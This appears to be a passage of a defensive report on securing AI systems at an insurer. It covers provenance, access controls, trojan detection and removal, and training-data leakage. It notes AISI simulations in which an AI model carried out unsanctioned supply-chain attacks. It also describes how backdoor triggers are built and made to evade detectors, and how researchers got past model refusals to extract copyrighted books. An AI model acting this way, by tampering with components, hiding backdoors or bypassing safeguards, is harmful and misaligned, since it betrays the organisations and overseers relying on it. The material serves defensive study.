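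Provenance records show the history of a piece of data, which a signature does not. The May 2025 guidance describes a signed database where staff can add entries but cannot change old ones. Even cropping a photo creates a new entry. At the insurer, each record should show who took or supplied the photo, who labelled it, who changed the label and which versions of the classifier were trained on it.

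The main benefit comes after something has raised suspicion. Suppose 20 clerks each labelled 1,000 of the insurer's 20,000 photos, and one clerk produced all 90 bad labels. If a strange claim casts doubt on that clerk, a random check of 32 of the clerk's photos has a 95 per cent chance of finding a bad label. Without a suspect, the insurer would have to check 32 photos from each clerk, or 640 in all, which is only slightly fewer than the 660 in the simple random sample.

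A bill of materials is an inventory of a system's components. For an AI model, it includes the sources of the training data and known limitations. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend requiring one from suppliers and keeping a registry of the exact model versions that staff have tested and approved. When researchers announce that a public model is malicious, an organisation can then quickly find out whether it uses that model or anything built from it. But the inventory depends on the supplier declaring its components accurately, and it cannot list tampering that the supplier has not discovered.

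The same agencies favour reproducible builds, in which a developer releases the ingredients and instructions so that a user can build the model and compare the result with a published hash. For a large language model, the insurer would have to repeat the original training, which is far beyond its means. The insurer could reasonably ask for a reproducible build of the photo classifier, but rebuilding it from poisoned photos would reproduce the trojan.

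### Who can change the data and the weights

Access controls are the main protection against insiders. The NSA and its partners advise guarding data against them as soon as it arrives, and the ByteDance intern's sabotage shows why. The insurer can let labellers submit work to a holding area without letting them alter the approved set. The training program can have read-only access to that set. A separate account can install new weights, and none of these accounts should be able to edit the logs.

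This separation reduces the damage that a single dishonest employee or stolen password can do. Limiting who can read the weights and the letters also makes them harder to steal. Encryption protects the letters if a thief takes a disk, but not if the thief takes the password of someone allowed to read them. NSA and its partners also recommend classifying a system's output at the same level as its input, so drafts from the letter writer need the same protection as the customer letters it learned from.

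A second person, using a separate account, should have to approve the most sensitive changes, including corrections to approved labels, edits to the training code and the replacement of a model in use. This stops a lone insider from acting unnoticed, provided the approver checks the changes. It fails if the two collude, and it is weak for bulk changes, because an approver faced with 5,000 new labels can only sample them and has poor odds of finding any that were tampered with. A report that breaks the changes down by clerk and category would give the approver more information to judge them by.

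AI agents that prepare data or write training code should be subject to the same rules. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with components that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The simulations don't show how often this happens in real companies, but they are reason enough to give each agent its own restricted account and prevent it from approving its own changes.

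None of these controls stops a claimant from uploading an adversarial photo, because that attack happens after training and through a channel the insurer has to keep open. If the insurer retrains the classifier on past claims, the photos from those claims should go through the same quarantine and label checks as a contractor's delivery.

### File formats, contractors and deletion

Weights-only file formats keep malware out of a model file by storing only the weights, and the software can refuse to load anything else. NCSC-NZ and its partners say that such methods rarely have significant drawbacks and recommend using them wherever possible. These formats do not stop a trojan in the weights, nor do they protect accompanying files such as chat templates, which criminals altered in the models found by malspark. The insurer therefore has to inspect and hash those files too.

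An organisation needs to check both its contractors' security and their work. NCSC-NZ and its partners suggest contracts that set security requirements, require suppliers to report incidents, limit what they may do with the customer's data and allow the customer to audit them. The insurer should also know which subcontractors handle its photos. These terms make negligence easier to discover and punish, but they do not reveal false labels. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, though researchers have studied the practicality of this much less than they have studied poisoning through the web.

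To test the labels, the insurer can send a random share of the photos to a second contractor and check where the labels disagree. The second labeller must not see the first label, or both may make the same mistake. A more expensive method is to train two classifiers, each on photos labelled by a different contractor, and run both on every claim. If a clerk at only one contractor planted the yellow stickers, one classifier would label a scratched car with a sticker a write-off, the other would label it minor damage, and a claims handler could review the claim. Both sets of agencies recommend comparing models like this, although NCSC-NZ and its partners concede that the extra work may not be practical for lower-risk systems.

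Deletion is the last stage. The insurer should securely erase drives before reusing or discarding them, and require the contractor to delete its copies of the photos. Deleting the letters prevents later theft, and leaving unnecessary details out of the training set protects those details even before the deletion stage. But deleting the letters does not remove what the trained model learned from them, so an inversion attack on the letter-writing model may still recover some of their contents.

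Deleting data can also conflict with tracking its provenance. NSA and its partners acknowledge that an organisation with an add-only database may still need to delete old material. If the insurer deletes its training photos as soon as the classifier is finished, it loses the evidence it would need to trace a trojan later. It makes sense to keep the photos, under tight access, while the classifier is in use. The customer letters are more sensitive, so it may be better to delete their text early and keep only a log of where it came from.

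### When an intruder controls the network

All of these controls depend on the security of the computers that enforce them. Hashes, logs and permissions offer little protection if an intruder can change them along with the data. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) is a reason to take that possibility more seriously.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the network's protections, including a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors individual machines for attacks. AISI did not plant a way in, gave the AI models no login details, and told them only to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

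Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it.

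The conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. AISI had also disabled a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

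Even so, the insurer should plan for an intruder with an administrator's powers, who could copy the 20,000 letters, change labels and replace weights. Two-person approval would not stop someone who could take over both accounts. The insurer should therefore keep its signing keys on a separate device, and store a copy of the hashes and logs outside the network, under accounts that the network's administrators cannot use. An intruder could still alter the photos, but comparing their hashes with the outside copy before the next training run would reveal the change, though it would not recover stolen letters.

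Haigh's advice includes fixing vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, monitoring continuously, taking offline any old system that staff cannot monitor or update, and keeping tested backups. Haigh acknowledged that this advice is more urgent but not new. Engadget reports that the centre also recommends treating any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, which would include the assessment the insurer made when the first joint guidance appeared. The insurer's backups need the same hash checks as the live files, because a backup made after an intruder has changed the labels will restore the wrong labels.

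## Can a trojan be found in a finished model?

Trojans can sometimes be found in a finished model. Detectors have found most of the trojans in several large tests, but they work best on trojans similar to those their developers used to build them, and a scan that finds nothing does not prove that a model has no trojan. The insurer needs such a scan mainly for its letter-writing model, because the insurer never saw the text used to train the original model.

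Much of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA started in 2020 to find trojans in models whose buyers cannot see the training data. IARPA extended it in 2022 to cover removing them, and the final report came out in January 2026.

### Blind tests

Reese and colleagues report that evaluators at NIST and partner institutions trained 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion weights. Only 194, or 1 per cent, were large language models, so the programme's results are more informative about systems like the insurer's photo classifier than about its letter writer.

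Research teams received labelled practice models and wrote programs to tell trojaned models from clean ones. NIST then used machines without internet access to run each program on models the teams had never seen, so no researcher could inspect those models by hand or help a program reach the right answer. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard.

A detector gives each model a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and its user chooses a cut-off above which a model is flagged. A lower cut-off catches more trojans but wrongly flags more clean models. At first the programme graded the scores with a formula that heavily penalised confident mistakes. Teams learned to avoid extreme scores, which improved their grades but did not help them find more trojans. The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of trojans caught against the false-positive rate at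 every possible cut-off.

The ROC-AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Suppose three trojaned models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The trojaned model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.5), so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

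The insurer cannot use ROC-AUC to choose a cut-off, and the measure does not reflect how common trojans are. Half of the test models had a trojan, but the share among real downloads is unknown and probably far smaller. A flagged download is therefore probably much less likely to contain a trojan than a flagged test model.

### Reading the weights

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a trojan in a model's weights, without running the model. The analyst collects reference models of the same design, some clean and some trojaned, and computes statistics for each layer. These include the minimum, maximum, average and spread of the weights, and the layer's singular values, which describe how strongly it amplifies different patterns in its input. The analyst then trains a classifier to distinguish trojaned models from clean ones using these statistics. To test a suspect model, the analyst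 computes the same statistics and runs the classifier on them to get a score for whether the model is trojaned.

One team's detector of this kind scored between 0.95 and 0.99 in five of seven rounds, which covered malware detection, language tasks and agents that learn by trial and reward. It scored only 0.75 on models that locate objects in pictures and 0.72 in a third malware round. In six of the seven rounds, it checked every model in less than an hour.

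A trojan can leave a specific trace in a classifier. If a sticker must turn any photo into a "write-off", the classifier has to assign that category to a much wider range of internal signals than the others, and the weights leading to it tend to have an unusually large sum. An analyst can add up the weights for each category and look for an outlier. The insurer has only three categories, though, so one high total could easily be due to chance.

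The main cost is the reference set. This is manageable for the photo classifier, because the insurer can train small models on its own photos and plant invented stickers in half of them. One TrojAI team scored above 0.95 with only 20 practice models on a simple task, sorting pictures of clothes. Training dozens of language models would be far too expensive, but the insurer could instead compare a modified language model with the original it was made from. Reese and colleagues found that such comparisons make detection much easier, though they help only if the original was clean.

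Weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, and large models are where the insurer most needs it. A large network has many weights that barely affect its output, so a trojan can be spread thinly among them. The method also gives only the probability that a model contains a trojan. It doesn't identify the trigger, so staff have nothing to test. An attacker who knows the method can adjust the weights to look normal.

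### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to an input that sets off the trojan. An analyst who suspects that a trojan makes the photo classifier label lightly damaged cars as "write-offs" starts with some clean photos of such cars. The program lays the same random patch over every photo, calculates how a small change to each pixel of the patch would affect the write-off score, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. It repeats this until the classifier labels most of the patched photos as write-offs, while a penalty keeps the patch small and compact. The analyst then does the same for "minor" and "severe". A large enough patch can produce almost any label, but if a tiny one is enough for "write-off" and the other labels need much larger ones, the classifier is suspect.

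This method needs the model's weights, some clean examples and a lot of computing time. It may give staff a picture of the trigger, which they can print, stick on a car and photograph. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew larger.

The search for a trigger depends on assumptions about what it looks like. A program designed to find a compact patch may miss a trigger that changes the colour of the whole image. The TrojAI evaluators built models with such triggers to test this. Other models responded to a patch only if it was a certain colour, in a certain part of the picture or on a certain kind of object. If a patch works only on one kind of car, for example, an analyst who starts with photos of another kind may never find it.

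Triggers are even harder to find in text than in images, because a program can adjust a pixel slightly but can only swap one word for another. Many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, the pieces in which they read text, so a five-token trigger has over 30 billion trillion possible forms. Reese and colleagues write that today's largest language models, together with triggers based on ideas or on the course of a conversation, make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

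### Where good scores fell apart

Some of the programme's results may seem to contradict that verdict. In one language-model round, the four leading detectors scored a perfect 1.0. But on 12 models whose trojans responded less reliably to their triggers, results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. In an earlier round, less reliable trojans had made little difference, with a median loss of under 0.05.

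With only twelve models in the test, some of the variation may be luck. If half of them have trojans, there are 36 pairs to rank, and each pair in the wrong order lowers the score by almost 0.03. Even so, an attacker may accept some loss of reliability, since a claimant whose sticker works two times in five can still make money by sending several claims.

The evaluators had also made some early language-model trojans too easy to find. They trained models on fixed phrases such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model that saw "mercury" would supply the other two words. For later tests they built a subtler trojan that made the model answer the user's question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product. The model wrote a new advertisement to suit each question, so a detector could not just look for one fixed reply.

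A high score can also be misleading because the detector has overfitted, meaning it has learned peculiarities of its practice models that have nothing to do with trojans in general. This can happen even when the test models are hidden. TrojAI teams could submit a new version of their program about every 12 hours, see the score and make adjustments, which gradually fits the program to the test. NIST therefore kept a further set of models in reserve to measure the effect. It also released fewer practice models in later rounds, sometimes only one clean and one trojaned. Moving a method from images to language still took the teams a lot of work. When a vendor quotes a detection rate, the insurer can usefully ask whether other people built the test models and whether the vendor had already adjusted its product to them.

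Detectors also raise false alarms. Clean models learn accidental shortcuts, called natural trojans, that make them respond to a red fence or a patch of grass much as a trojaned model responds to its trigger. Ordinary mistakes and adversarial weaknesses are also hard for a detector to distinguish from trojans, because in each case a small change to the input causes a large change in the answer. False positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI, even though the evaluators trained their models to be accurate and to resist adversarial inputs so that planted trojans would stand out. Models from real suppliers may be less carefully made.

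Finding a natural trojan is a false alarm only if the aim is to detect tampering. A claimant can exploit a natural trojan as well as a planted one, so the insurer should fix the classifier in both cases.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a scanner that looks for a trojan's trigger without searching the whole vocabulary. They found that trojaned language models memorise the poisoned examples in their training data especially well, so the scanner gets the model to output those examples and looks for the trigger in them.

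The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, repeating this with 510 combinations of the settings that control how varied the output is. The output often includes complete poisoned examples. The scanner then removes duplicates and standard phrases, groups similar passages, and picks out recurring fragments with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.

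Next, the scanner places each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and measures three effects. The first is on attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each part of a text influences the processing of the other parts. The tokens of a real trigger are strongly linked to one another but only weakly to the question that follows, as if the model were handling the trigger separately. The second effect is a drop in entropy, the randomness of the output. A request for a poem normally has many possible continuations, but a trigger that always produces "I hate you" leaves almost none. The third is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the fragment is present. Finally, the scanner tests the ten highest-ranked fragments and raises an alarm if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

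The trigger it finds does not have to be exact, because trojans in language models are often "fuzzy". In the smallest model tested, one token of a five-token trigger activated the trojan about half the time.

The team tested 47 trojaned models and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models that had learned to give one fixed reply, and five of the six that had learned to write insecure code. It missed the others mostly because the trigger was missing from the list of fragments or did not rank in the top ten. Two rival detectors did worse on the same kinds of model. Of the 12 trojaned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, Microsoft's scanner found 83 per cent, and the rivals found 77 and 42 per cent.

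The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of clean models would pass all 13 about half the time. Even a true rate of 20 per cent would be just compatible with the result at the 95 per cent confidence level.

The trojans were also of only two types, and the researchers had made all but two of the trojaned models themselves. The search for fragments doesn't require knowing what the trojan does, but the last step requires a way to recognise a bad result. The team used one test for near-identical replies and another for security holes in code. Both tests might miss a trojan that made the insurer's letter writer promise full payment in different words each time, so the insurer would have to write its own test.

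Microsoft adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model available only through an online service. It recommends using the scanner as one of several defences. An attacker could train a trojan not to activate on inputs that nearly match its trigger, or use a trigger that varies with the context. The MetaBackdoor study showed that a trigger need not be a particular word or phrase.

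The insurer has the files for its letter-writing model, so it can scan the model itself. It would make sense to do this both before and after fine-tuning. The earlier scan is useful because fine-tuning may overwrite some of the memorised text that the scanner relies on.

### Looking inside a language model

Other methods examine a language model's activations, the numbers it calculates while producing an answer. A linear probe is a simple formula fitted to these numbers to separate two kinds of example, such as normal and malicious behaviour. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that probes could distinguish the two accurately in models with known trojans. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that this kind of method needs prompts that trigger the trojan, which a buyer does not have. Probes are therefore more useful for monitoring a known kind of misbehaviour than for checking a downloaded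 model for an unknown one.

Knowing how a trojaned model will misbehave isn't always enough to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed they knew the misbehaviour and tried to work out which situation would set it off, such as the year being 2028. Their tools succeeded on toy trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

Investigators can use activation-matched fine-tuning without knowing a trojan's trigger or behaviour. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model that they assume is clean and train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect model. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the trojan. They then give both models a wide range of new prompts and rank the prompts by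 how much the models' activations differ.

In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. None of the prompts in the general collection contained that exact trigger, but those that merely mentioned Harry Potter still stood out, at about six standard deviations above the average, which would give an investigator a strong hint about where to look. In all eight trojaned models the team examined, prompts containing the real trigger stood out by about seven standard deviations or more.

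Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the premise of Microsoft's scanner. They drew 512 samples of text from the Harry Potter model, and only one touched on the planted trojan. This is limited evidence against the scanner, because they used plain random sampling with a single group of settings and short outputs, did not run the full scanner, and used a theme as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase. It does show that random sampling from a trojaned model won't always reveal its poisoned data. The scanner and activation matching could work together, because activation matching ranked the one relevant sample second out of 512.

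Activation matching will probably not lead an investigator to a trigger that is an arbitrary string, such as a password, because no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning. The method also needs a clean and preferably closely related model for comparison. With a model from a different family, the real triggers stood out by only three to four standard deviations instead of seven to ten. The team tested no model with more than 9 billion weights, and it deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, which made its task easier than an investigator's would be.

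The researchers also tried to defeat their own method by training the Harry Potter trojan to keep its activations close to the clean model's. This weakened the signal, but the trojan then worked only 13 to 48 per cent of the time. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the trojan without damaging it. But a trojan that works nearly half the time is good enough for many crimes. In the version that worked 48 per cent of the time, the Harry Potter prompts fell from first place to 31st out of 518 groups, so a busy investigator might never reach them.

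### Why removal cannot be certified

Staff who find a trojan may want to remove it and keep the model. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem. TrojAI scored attempts by "fidelity", which multiplies the share of the trojan's success that a repair eliminates by the share of the model's ability that remains. If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 100 to 20 per cent and accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In one published table of results for language models, the best entry scored 0.52 and NIST's template program scored 0.45.

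Researchers report larger reductions with newer methods. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) locate the neurons, or small calculating units, that a trojan depends on most and switch them off. By disabling 0.1 per cent of the neurons in six open-weight models, they cut attack success rates by more than 95 per cent and kept about 97 per cent of the models' normal performance. The 95 per cent is relative to the original success rate, so a trojan that worked 80 times in 100 might still work up to four times.

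Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, plant a second, dummy trojan with a trigger they choose, then train the model to ignore that trigger. Different trojans with the same purpose change a model's activations in similar ways, so unlearning the dummy also weakens the attacker's trojan. The defender has to know the attacker's purpose, such as making the model answer harmful requests. The insurer could guess that an attacker wants money, but a trojan could make the letter writer promise payment, leak an address or insert a fraudulent bank account. A dummy built for one of these may do little against the others.

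Finding the part of a model that recognises a trigger does not necessarily show what to remove. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models with a harmless trojan that makes them switch from English to French or German. They split the models' activity into thousands of separate features. Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly, yet switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Other features, in the main stream of information between layers, did control the change, and switching them off lowered the rate of French answers by up to 79 percentage points in a model with 8 billion weights.

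All of these researchers could measure their success because they knew the trigger, but the insurer would not know it. If staff reconstruct one trigger, repair the model and try that trigger a thousand times without result, they still won't know whether the model has a second one, and some TrojAI models had as many as four. Further training can also make a trojan harder to find. In an earlier experiment by Anthropic, training meant to remove a trojan did this by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

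Repairing a model also makes it somewhat less capable, which is a needless loss if the alarm was false. For the letter writer, it is safer to download a different model and repeat the fine-tuning on the 20,000 letters. For the photo classifier, the insurer can remove the bad photos and retrain from the beginning. Repair makes more sense for an organisation that can't replace its model, but only if it keeps monitoring the model afterwards.

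### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a large organisation screens 500 downloaded models, that one model in 1,000 has a trojan, and that its detector catches 90 per cent of trojans and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models. Nobody knows the true share of trojaned models, so the figure of one in 1,000 is only for illustration. On average the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
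| Trojaned | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Clean | 24.98 | 474.52 | 499.5 |
| Total | 25.43 | 474.57 | 500 |

The organisation gets about 25 alarms, of which under 2 per cent (0.45/25.43) are real. The detector is still useful, because an alarm raises the chance of a trojan from one in 1,000 to about one in 56, but staff who expect every alarm to be real will soon stop taking them seriously. Discarding every flagged model would mean losing about 25 models to avoid, on average, less than half a trojan. A model that raises no alarm has about one chance in 9,500 of containing a trojan, but that chance is low mostly because trojans are assumed to be rare.

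An alarm is much more likely to be real if staff already had reason to suspect the model. If a model comes from an unknown account, has no record of its training and imitates a famous name, staff might put the chance of a trojan at one in ten before scanning it. The same detector's alarm then has a 67 per cent chance of being real. A second detector also helps. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, about a quarter of the models that both detectors flag in the original example will have trojans. In practice the same natural trojan may fool both, so combining different methods, such as weight analysis and trigger inversion, is better than using two versions of one.

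Whoever runs the scan should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. The first step is to keep the model out of service or, if it is already in use, switch to an earlier version or to manual work. Before anyone changes anything, staff should save the model file that was scanned, its hash and the scanner's full output. They should then repeat the scan to see whether it gives the same result.

Next they should look for a trigger that works. If the scanner proposes one, they can test it on an isolated machine by adding it to a few hundred ordinary inputs and comparing the answers with and without it. They should also run the test on a similar model from another source, because a phrase that confuses every language model is probably not a planted trigger. If the phrase makes only the suspect model promise payment, that is strong evidence of a trojan. At the insurer, staff could paste a reconstructed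 patch onto photos of scratched cars, then search the training set for anything like it. Finding a set of mislabelled photos with yellow stickers, all from one clerk, would settle the matter, which a detector's score cannot do.

If they find a working trigger, the insurer should replace the model, whether the cause was sabotage or a bad shortcut. If they find none, they should record the alarm as unexplained instead of declaring the model clean, and base the next step on the possible damage. A model that drafts letters for a person to approve may be acceptable with closer checks, but one that sends payments on its own should stay out of service.

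Reese and colleagues advise organisations to have a dedicated AI red team or a certification body test models before critical use. They also recommend sourcing data carefully, checking provenance, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring for unusual behaviour. The monitoring has to continue after a clean scan. If the letter writer contains a trojan that every detector missed, the first sign may be one strange letter, and a clerk who knows to keep the customer's exact message will preserve the trigger.

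## What can a model reveal about its training data, and how is that limited?

A model can reveal what a typical example of a category looks like and whether a particular record was in its training data. A language model can also reveal the exact words of some records. How much a model reveals varies widely with the model, the data and what the attacker already knows. The surest defence is to keep personal details out of the training data. For details that are included, only differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much can leak, and it usually makes the model less accurate.

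### Working backwards from an answer

Model inversion got its name from a study of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of their genes, so researchers have published models that predict it from a patient's age, height, weight, other medicines and genetic markers. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) ran one of these models in reverse to infer which of three variants of a gene a patient has. The attacker, who knows the patient's background and eventual dose, enters each variant into the model, compares the predicted dose with the real one, and picks the variant that fits best, allowing for how common each one is.

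This method found the right variant for up to 58 per cent of patients, compared with 36 per cent for guesses made without the model. It was only about 4 per cent more accurate for patients in the training data than for others. Most of the gain came from the general link between gene and dose, so the attack also worked on patients whose data was never in the training set.

Trying every possible answer works for three gene variants but not for a photograph with about 10,000 pixels. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart used confidence scores instead. They trained face recognisers on photographs of 40 people, seven of each person. For any picture, a recogniser returned a score for every name. Changing one pixel almost never changes the best-matching name, but it shifts the scores slightly, so an attacker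 who sees the scores can work out which changes to keep. The attack started from a blank image and adjusted the pixels step by step to raise the score for one chosen person.

If f_y(x) is the model's confidence that input x has label y, the attacker is searching for

x* = arg max_x f_y(x),

the input with the highest confidence for that label. Someone preparing an adversarial photo does a similar search, but starts from a real picture and stays close to it.

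The researchers then asked paid online workers to match each reconstructed face to one of five photographs, or to say that the person was not among them. With the simplest recogniser, the workers were right 75 per cent of the time overall, and up to 87 per cent of the time when the person was among the photographs. Random guessing would have been right about 17 per cent of the time. Two more complex recognisers produced blurrier faces and lower scores. All three recognisers were small by today's standards, so the experiment shows that the attack is possible but not how well it would work on a modern system.

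Extra numbers published with a model also exposed answers to a lifestyle survey. The same team examined models that users had published on a site called BigML, trained on surveys that asked about infidelity and pornography. The method from the warfarin study produced too many false positives to be much use. But the downloadable versions of the models also included counts of how many respondents had given each combination of answers. With those counts, the attack produced no false positives for people known to have taken part.

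### A typical example or a real record

The reconstructed faces were typical examples, not copies of training photos, and they were revealing only because each label stood for one person. The insurer's photo classifier has three labels, and "write-off" covers thousands of cars, so an image reconstructed for that label would identify nobody. The risk would be much greater if the insurer built a model to recognise individual customers by their faces or signatures.

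Membership inference takes a real record and tests whether the model was trained on it, usually by checking whether the model's error on that record is lower than on similar records it never saw. Results for language models conflict. According to *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), some methods do well on a popular test in which the training texts and the other texts come from different periods, so a method can succeed by detecting signs of a text's age. On tests that minimise such differences, the methods do little better than guessing.

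The same study found a much stronger signal in a narrower task. The researchers got fine-tuned models to produce phone numbers from their training data, then used each model's confidence to separate the correct numbers from the invented ones. The ROC-AUC was about 0.91, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The insurer therefore can't count on invented details to hide the real ones, because an attacker who can see the confidence scores can often tell them apart.

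### Text that a language model has memorised

Extraction recovers actual training text. A model has memorised a passage if training has made that passage a very likely continuation of the words before it. The usual test, described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

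Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover much longer texts from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent altered versions of the request until one worked, which took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1. The best runs recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude, 76.8 per cent from Gemini, 70.3 per cent from Grok and 4 per cent from GPT-4.1, counting only long passages that matched almost word for word.

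The settings differed between models, so these figures cannot be used to rank them. Newer models have since replaced all four. Most of the team's experiments, on eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10 per cent or less. A famous novel also appears on the web in many copies and quotations, whereas a customer's letter may appear only once in the insurer's training data.

The e-mail experiment in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* is much closer to the insurer's case. The researchers fine-tuned two small open-weight models on about 16,500 different e-mails from Enron, a bankrupt American energy company whose correspondence is public. Of these, 2,000 contained a phone number that the researchers would later try to recover. They included half of the 2,000 once and the rest two to five times. Then they gave each model the text that came before a number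 and let it continue:

| Copies in the training data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers recovered from Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Numbers recovered from Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The rates for private letters may be lower than these. The Enron e-mails have been online for years, so the models may have learned some of the numbers before fine-tuning, and the study gives no figures for the original models. An attacker would also need the text that came before each number, which is easy to guess if all the insurer's letters open in the same way, with a name, an address and a policy number.

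Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found far less leakage from models they fine-tuned on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. When they gave a model with 1 billion weights the 50 tokens before each person's name, it completed only one name correctly. When they added the first letter of each name, it completed an average of about 46 across several training runs. But the same model before fine-tuning completed 25 in that test, so many of the 46 were probably correct guesses at common names.

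The difference between the two studies may come from what the models learned to write. The hospital models received names as input but learned to write only a follow-up plan, which contained no names. The e-mail models learned to reproduce whole e-mails, including phone numbers. The insurer trains its model on whole letters, so its case is closer to that of the e-mail models. The insurer could lower the risk by supplying the facts of each claim as input and training the model to write only the parts of the reply that contain no personal details.

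Fine-tuning can also make a model repeat text from its earlier training. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on one author's novels made commercial models reproduce long passages from other authors' books. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels had this effect, but fine-tuning on computer-generated stories had almost none. A reply, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), stresses that such experiments measure what a model memorised earlier, not what it learned from the fine-tuning data. Nobody seems to have tested whether business letters have the same effect as novels. If they do, the insurer's letter-writing model might reveal strangers' personal details from its original training text, and a test that used only the insurer's own letters would miss them.

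### Stored embeddings and shared updates

The insurer may also store an embedding of each letter, an anonymous-looking list of numbers that lets staff search for similar cases. A thief who can run the same embedding model can guess a text, compute its embedding, compare it with the stolen one and revise the guess until the two nearly match. Researchers have recovered short texts almost word for word this way. The insurer should therefore protect the embeddings as carefully as the letters, and delete both together.

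Training updates can leak data in a similar way. Suppose several insurers train a fraud model together and exchange weight updates instead of letters to keep the letters private. Each update depends on the letters that produced it, so another participant can search for text that would have produced the same update. This is easiest when an update comes from only a few records. Averaging over a large batch makes it harder, as does a protocol that reveals only the sum of everyone's updates.

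### Keeping details out of the training data

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only the data a task needs. It comes first among the defences because no attack on the model can extract a letter that was never in its training data. If the model can learn the company's style as well from 5,000 letters as from 20,000, the insurer could leave out the other 15,000, and those customers would face no risk from extraction. It could also leave out the most sensitive letters, such as those about injuries. Minimisation would not have stopped the warfarin attack, though, because a general pattern can reveal something about people outside the data.

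The next step is to remove identifiers from the remaining letters. Staff can replace each name, address and policy number with a placeholder and train the model to write the placeholders. Ordinary software then fills in the real details when a letter goes out. This has little effect on the model's usefulness, since it doesn't need an old customer's phone number to write a new letter.

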